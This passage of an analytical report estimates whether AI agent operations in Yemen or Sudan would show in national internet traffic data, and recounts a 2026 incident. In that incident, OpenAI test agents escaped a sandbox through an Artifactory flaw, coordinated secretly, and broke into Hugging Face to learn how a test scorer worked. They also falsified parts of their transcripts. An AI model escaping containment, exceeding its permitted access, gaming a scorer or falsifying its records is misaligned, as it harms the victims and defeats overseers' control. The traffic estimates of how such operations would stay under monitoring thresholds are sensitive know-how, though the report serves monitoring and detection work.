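A lasting rise is easier to detect because an analyst can average over several weeks. Comparing the four weeks before the rise with the four weeks after it gives a standard deviation of 5 per cent × √(1/4 + 1/4), or 3.5 per cent, if the weeks vary independently. Traffic then has to rise by only 10.6 per cent to stand out, at which point the operation accounts for 9.6 per cent of the new total. Longer averages help less, since growth of 43 per cent a year adds 3 per cent a month.

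On these assumptions, an operation would have to supply about a tenth of the country's traffic to stand out in the national curve. If the national total were 100 Gbit/s, the operation would have to add about 10.6 Gbit/s for a month, or 15 Gbit/s for an hour.

### Agents that call a model abroad

Agents in Sana'a could run on ordinary computers and send their text to a model in a foreign data centre. Each call may include a long record of the agent's work so far. A record of 400 kilobytes holds about 400,000 characters of English, the length of a short novel. If 1,000 agents each send that much every ten seconds, the traffic is:

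1,000 × 400,000 bytes × 8 bits ÷ 10 seconds = 320 megabits per second (Mbit/s)

That is 0.3 per cent of the assumed national traffic. A hundred people on video calls, each uploading 3 Mbit/s, would send about as much. Reaching the threshold for a lasting rise would take about 33,000 agents, or 10,000 if Yemen's total is only 30 Gbit/s. The traffic estimate is too high if the model's host keeps the earlier text and each agent sends only what is new.

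The direction of the agents' traffic is more distinctive than its volume, because they mostly upload while households mostly download. If Yemen sends out one bit for every five it receives, 320 Mbit/s is 1.6 per cent of its outgoing traffic.

Kentik would be best placed to notice an AI operation, because its flow records might show a Yemeni network sending more traffic than usual to the company that hosts the model. But thousands of people using the same company's chatbot could produce a similar record.

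Cloudflare could count the calls only if the model's host uses Cloudflare's network. A thousand agents would send 100 requests a second. If ten million people in Yemen each send 200 requests a day through Cloudflare, the country averages about 23,000 a second, so the agents would add 0.4 per cent.

Cloudflare also ranks AI services by the number of lookups for their names at its 1.1.1.1 resolver. The ranking can change quickly. Belson reports in *No hallucinations here* that the Chinese service DeepSeek first appeared in ninth place on 26 January 2025 and was third by 29 January. But the published graph combines lookups from all countries. A computer also normally reuses an address for a while after looking it up, so a thousand calls to a service may require only a few lookups.

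### A model copied in and run locally

An AI model consists largely of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. A model with one trillion parameters at one byte each takes up 1 terabyte, or 8,000 gigabits. Copying it at 1 Gbit/s takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours, and adds 1 per cent to national traffic during that time. At Yemen's average download speed of about 6 Mbit/s, copying would take more than 15 days.

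A faster connection might not make the copy stand out. Even if the whole model arrived within one of the 15-minute blocks that Cloudflare's software uses, it would add only 8.9 Gbit/s on average, or 9 per cent, which is below the 15 per cent threshold. With a national total of 30 Gbit/s, it would add 30 per cent, but a large software update reaching many phones at once could also produce a single high block.

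Kentik's flow records could show the size and origin of the transfer. RIPE Atlas might measure longer delays if the transfer filled a link that carries a probe's traffic. An analyst could not tell from either source that the file was an AI model, since a company's backup or a video archive can also be a terabyte in size.

Once the model is running, it needs very little international traffic. A thousand agents that each generate 50 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) a second, at about four bytes per token, produce 1.6 Mbit/s of text. The long records that the agents in the previous example sent abroad would now stay inside the building. The agents' other work could easily use more international traffic. If each agent opened a 2-megabyte web page every minute, together they would download about 267 Mbit/s.

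Physical evidence is more promising than traffic data. A machine that holds a terabyte of parameters in fast memory needs many specialised chips, a steady power supply and cooling. Sudan has only three data centres, according to the Internet Society's *Sudan*. Their staff or electricity suppliers would have a better chance of noticing new machines than anyone monitoring traffic from abroad, although the machines could be in another building.

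### Training spread over several sites

When several sites train one model together, they must exchange their updates to its parameters. Suppose one site is in Sudan, the others are abroad, and the Sudanese site sends and receives one byte for each of a trillion parameters at every exchange.

If the sites exchange adjustments every ten seconds, the Sudanese site needs 800 Gbit/s in each direction. That is several times the country's estimated traffic, so the training could not take place. With one exchange an hour, the average is 2.2 Gbit/s each way, about 2 per cent of national traffic. With one a day, it is 93 Mbit/s. A smaller model would reduce all these figures in proportion. Whether such training would stand out therefore depends mostly on how often the sites exchange data.

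Steady traffic of this kind is easiest to see at night. If Sudan's total traffic falls from 100 to 30 Gbit/s at four in the morning, the site's share, at a constant 2.2 Gbit/s, rises from 2 to 7 per cent. But backups and software updates also run at night, so a raised night-time level would need further investigation.

Kentik could again see the volume and the networks at both ends. Route collectors would show a change only if the site announced its own addresses or its provider changed upstreams. If a new AS number appeared, an investigator could at least look up the organisation that registered it.

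### Scanning and intrusion

Scanning creates little traffic, but observers abroad are well placed to see it. Sending one 60-byte packet to each of the 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses in a day takes 24 Mbit/s. Such a scan would deliver about 500,000 packets to the ORION network telescope, one for each of its addresses.

One scanning machine would hardly change IODA's published telescope signal, because the signal counts the source addresses in a country and the machine adds only one. A researcher with access to the raw packets could identify the source address and the services the scanner was looking for, but could not tell from them whether an AI system or a person with a free scanning program had started the scan.

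A targeted intrusion can produce even less traffic. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports more than 17,000 events in its log of the attack. If each event moved 100 kilobytes, the total was about 1.7 gigabytes. Over a 48-hour weekend, that averages about 79 kilobits per second, roughly what 20 people in Yemen used in 2022.

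The table compares the estimates with a national total of 100 Gbit/s.

| Activity | Estimated traffic | Share of national traffic | Who could register it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 agents calling a model abroad | 320 Mbit/s | 0.3% | Kentik |
| Copying in a model of 1 terabyte | 1 Gbit/s for 2.2 hours | 1% | Kentik; perhaps RIPE Atlas |
| Text from 1,000 agents using a local model | 1.6 Mbit/s | 0.002% | Probably nobody |
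| Training with one exchange an hour | 2.2 Gbit/s each way | 2% | Kentik |
| Scanning all IPv4 addresses in a day | 24 Mbit/s | 0.02% | Operators of network telescopes |
| An intrusion with 17,000 actions | 0.08 Mbit/s | Under 0.0001% | Probably only the victim and the networks used |

None of these activities comes close to a tenth of the national total. A record in the last column would also leave most of the important questions unanswered. Encryption usually hides the content of the traffic. An operator can trace an address to a customer, but the customer may not know what is running on the connection. Evidence of the traffic's purpose has to come from the machines or the people who control them.

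### How the attack on Hugging Face came to light

The agents belonged to OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT. OpenAI published its *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* in August 2026. The company had been testing its models' hacking skills in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. The agents got out through a flaw in Artifactory, a program that supplied them with software packages, and entered Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

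The agents also used Artifactory to communicate with one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The researchers came from METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of AI systems.

If the average message or file was 10 kilobytes, the agents exchanged 700 megabytes in about five days, an average of 13 kilobits per second. That would be too little to see in any national traffic curve. The messages also stayed on OpenAI's infrastructure, where no public observatory could measure them.

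The people who noticed the agents worked at the two companies and had access to internal records.

| Date in 2026 | What people or monitoring tools noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access | The agents' use of Artifactory continued |
| 27 June | An OpenAI tool reported a port sweep, a search for open entry points on internal machines | Staff decided that the test could continue |
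| 5 July | An alert followed after the agents had overloaded Artifactory | OpenAI took the compromised installation offline and resumed tests on 7 July |
| By 16 July | Hugging Face's security software connected several suspicious signals | The company removed the intruders and published its account |
| 19 July | An OpenAI tool reported unusual requests from accounts linked to Artifactory | OpenAI connected its agents with the attack on 20 July |

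Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier alerts as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that some could have led to an earlier response. The 5 July alert is the closest to what an outage observatory detects, because the agents drew attention by making a service fail. But the service was internal, so IODA's probes and route counts would not have covered it.

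At first, neither company could identify the attacker from its own records. Hugging Face recognised an autonomous agent system but did not know which model it used. OpenAI initially saw no connection between its alert of 19 July and the break-in. The next day, its staff found Hugging Face login credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials, and its investigation had found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. The companies linked the two incidents by comparing private records.

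The agents' purpose took longer to establish. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's premises and examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. They concluded that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, not to steal the answers. These findings have limits because the researchers relied heavily on AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable, and because agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts. Without the transcripts, though, the attack could have passed for ordinary data theft.

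One incident cannot show how often such activity goes unnoticed. OpenAI and Hugging Face also had security staff and detailed logs, which an operator or victim in Yemen may lack.

### What Cloudflare's AI-bot statistics count

Cloudflare Radar has a page on AI traffic, but it may be of limited help in finding AI agents in a country. Belson explains that its chart of AI bots counts requests from programs on a public list called ai.robots.txt. Cloudflare recognises these programs by their user agent, a name sent with each request. OpenAI's crawler, for example, sends the name GPTBot. Since any program can send that name, some bots also sign their requests cryptographically. Cloudflare's records of those bots link to the signing information.

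The chart therefore measures declared bots visiting websites that use Cloudflare. Most of the well-known ones collect text for AI companies or fetch pages for those companies' users. An agent whose software is not on the list does not appear, nor does an AI model running in Khartoum unless it visits websites under a listed name. In 2025, Google's crawler made 4.5 per cent of requests for web pages and all other AI bots together made 4.2 per cent, according to Cloudflare.

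Radar's figure for all bots covers more programs but gives less detail about each one. It includes every request with a bot score below 30 on the 1-to-99 scale described in Cloudflare's *Bot classes*. Cloudflare explains that fixed rules assign a score of 1 to clear cases, and that a machine-learning model produces most other scores from features of the request. A low score does not distinguish an AI agent from a search engine or a price-checking script.

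News reports have sometimes overlooked this difference. In June 2026, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, announced that bots had overtaken people and credited the rapid growth of AI agents. SiliconANGLE's *AI agent web traffic has surpassed that of humans* (2026) attributed the entire 57.4 per cent share to agents, although the figure includes every kind of bot.

The bot share also depends on which requests are counted. The 57.4 per cent figure is for web pages. For requests of all kinds, TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026) found a bot share of 35.5 per cent in Radar's data for the third quarter of 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that the French security company Thales dates bots overtaking people to 2023, three years earlier than Cloudflare does.

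Country figures are even harder to interpret. In June 2026, bots made more than 90 per cent of requests from Gibraltar and more than three-quarters of those from Iran. *Bots have officially overtaken humans on the internet* (Thubron, 2026) attributes such figures to hosting companies, routing and VPNs rather than to large numbers of local bot operators. Iran's share may also have been high because the 88-day blackout had ended only days earlier and many people were probably not yet back online.

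The 1,000 agents in Yemen would barely change the national bot share. If 35.5 per cent of the country's 23,000 requests a second are already automated, another 100 automated requests a second would raise the share to 35.8 per cent. TechnologyChecker's figure for the worldwide bot share rose by 2.3 percentage points between the second and third quarters of 2026, almost eight times as much.

### Whether a quiet network would give an operation away

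New activity should be easier to notice on a small network. AdenNet has about 2 per cent of Yemen's internet users. If it also carries 2 per cent of the country's traffic, it carries 2 Gbit/s. The 1,000 agents would raise this by 16 per cent, just above the 15 per cent threshold for a single hour. They would raise the national total by only 0.3 per cent.

The agents' traffic would stand out more during a shutdown. Iran's traffic fell to well under 1 per cent of its previous level in February 2026. If Yemen's fell from 100 to 1 Gbit/s and the agents kept their connection, they would add almost a third to the remaining traffic.

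Yemen also has few links to the rest of the world, and TeleYemen has a monopoly on international connections, according to the World Bank. TeleYemen's engineers could see how full each link is and which customers are using it. A new customer who uploads 320 Mbit/s day and night should attract attention in a country where the average user needs 4 kbit/s.

This argument is strong for the operator but much weaker for an observatory abroad. Small networks probably vary more than large ones, because one university or one broken mast affects a larger share of their traffic. If AdenNet's standard deviation is 10 per cent instead of 5, the threshold rises to 30 per cent and the agents' traffic no longer reaches it. An outsider would also have to be watching AdenNet already, since Cloudflare's public alarms react only to drops and its graphs show relative values.

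New activity is also common in a war. An aid agency may open an office, an army may set up a headquarters, or a repaired cable may bring thousands of people back online. Any of these could add several hundred megabits per second of traffic. The operator might tell which it was by visiting the customer, but the incident at OpenAI shows that people with full access can see an alert and still let the activity continue.

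A quiet network would therefore be most useful to an investigator who already has a reason to look at it and can get the operator's records. Observers abroad could best prepare by saving the traffic history of small networks such as AdenNet, including the night-time level and the balance between uploads and downloads. They could then at least date a later rise and compare it with events on the ground.
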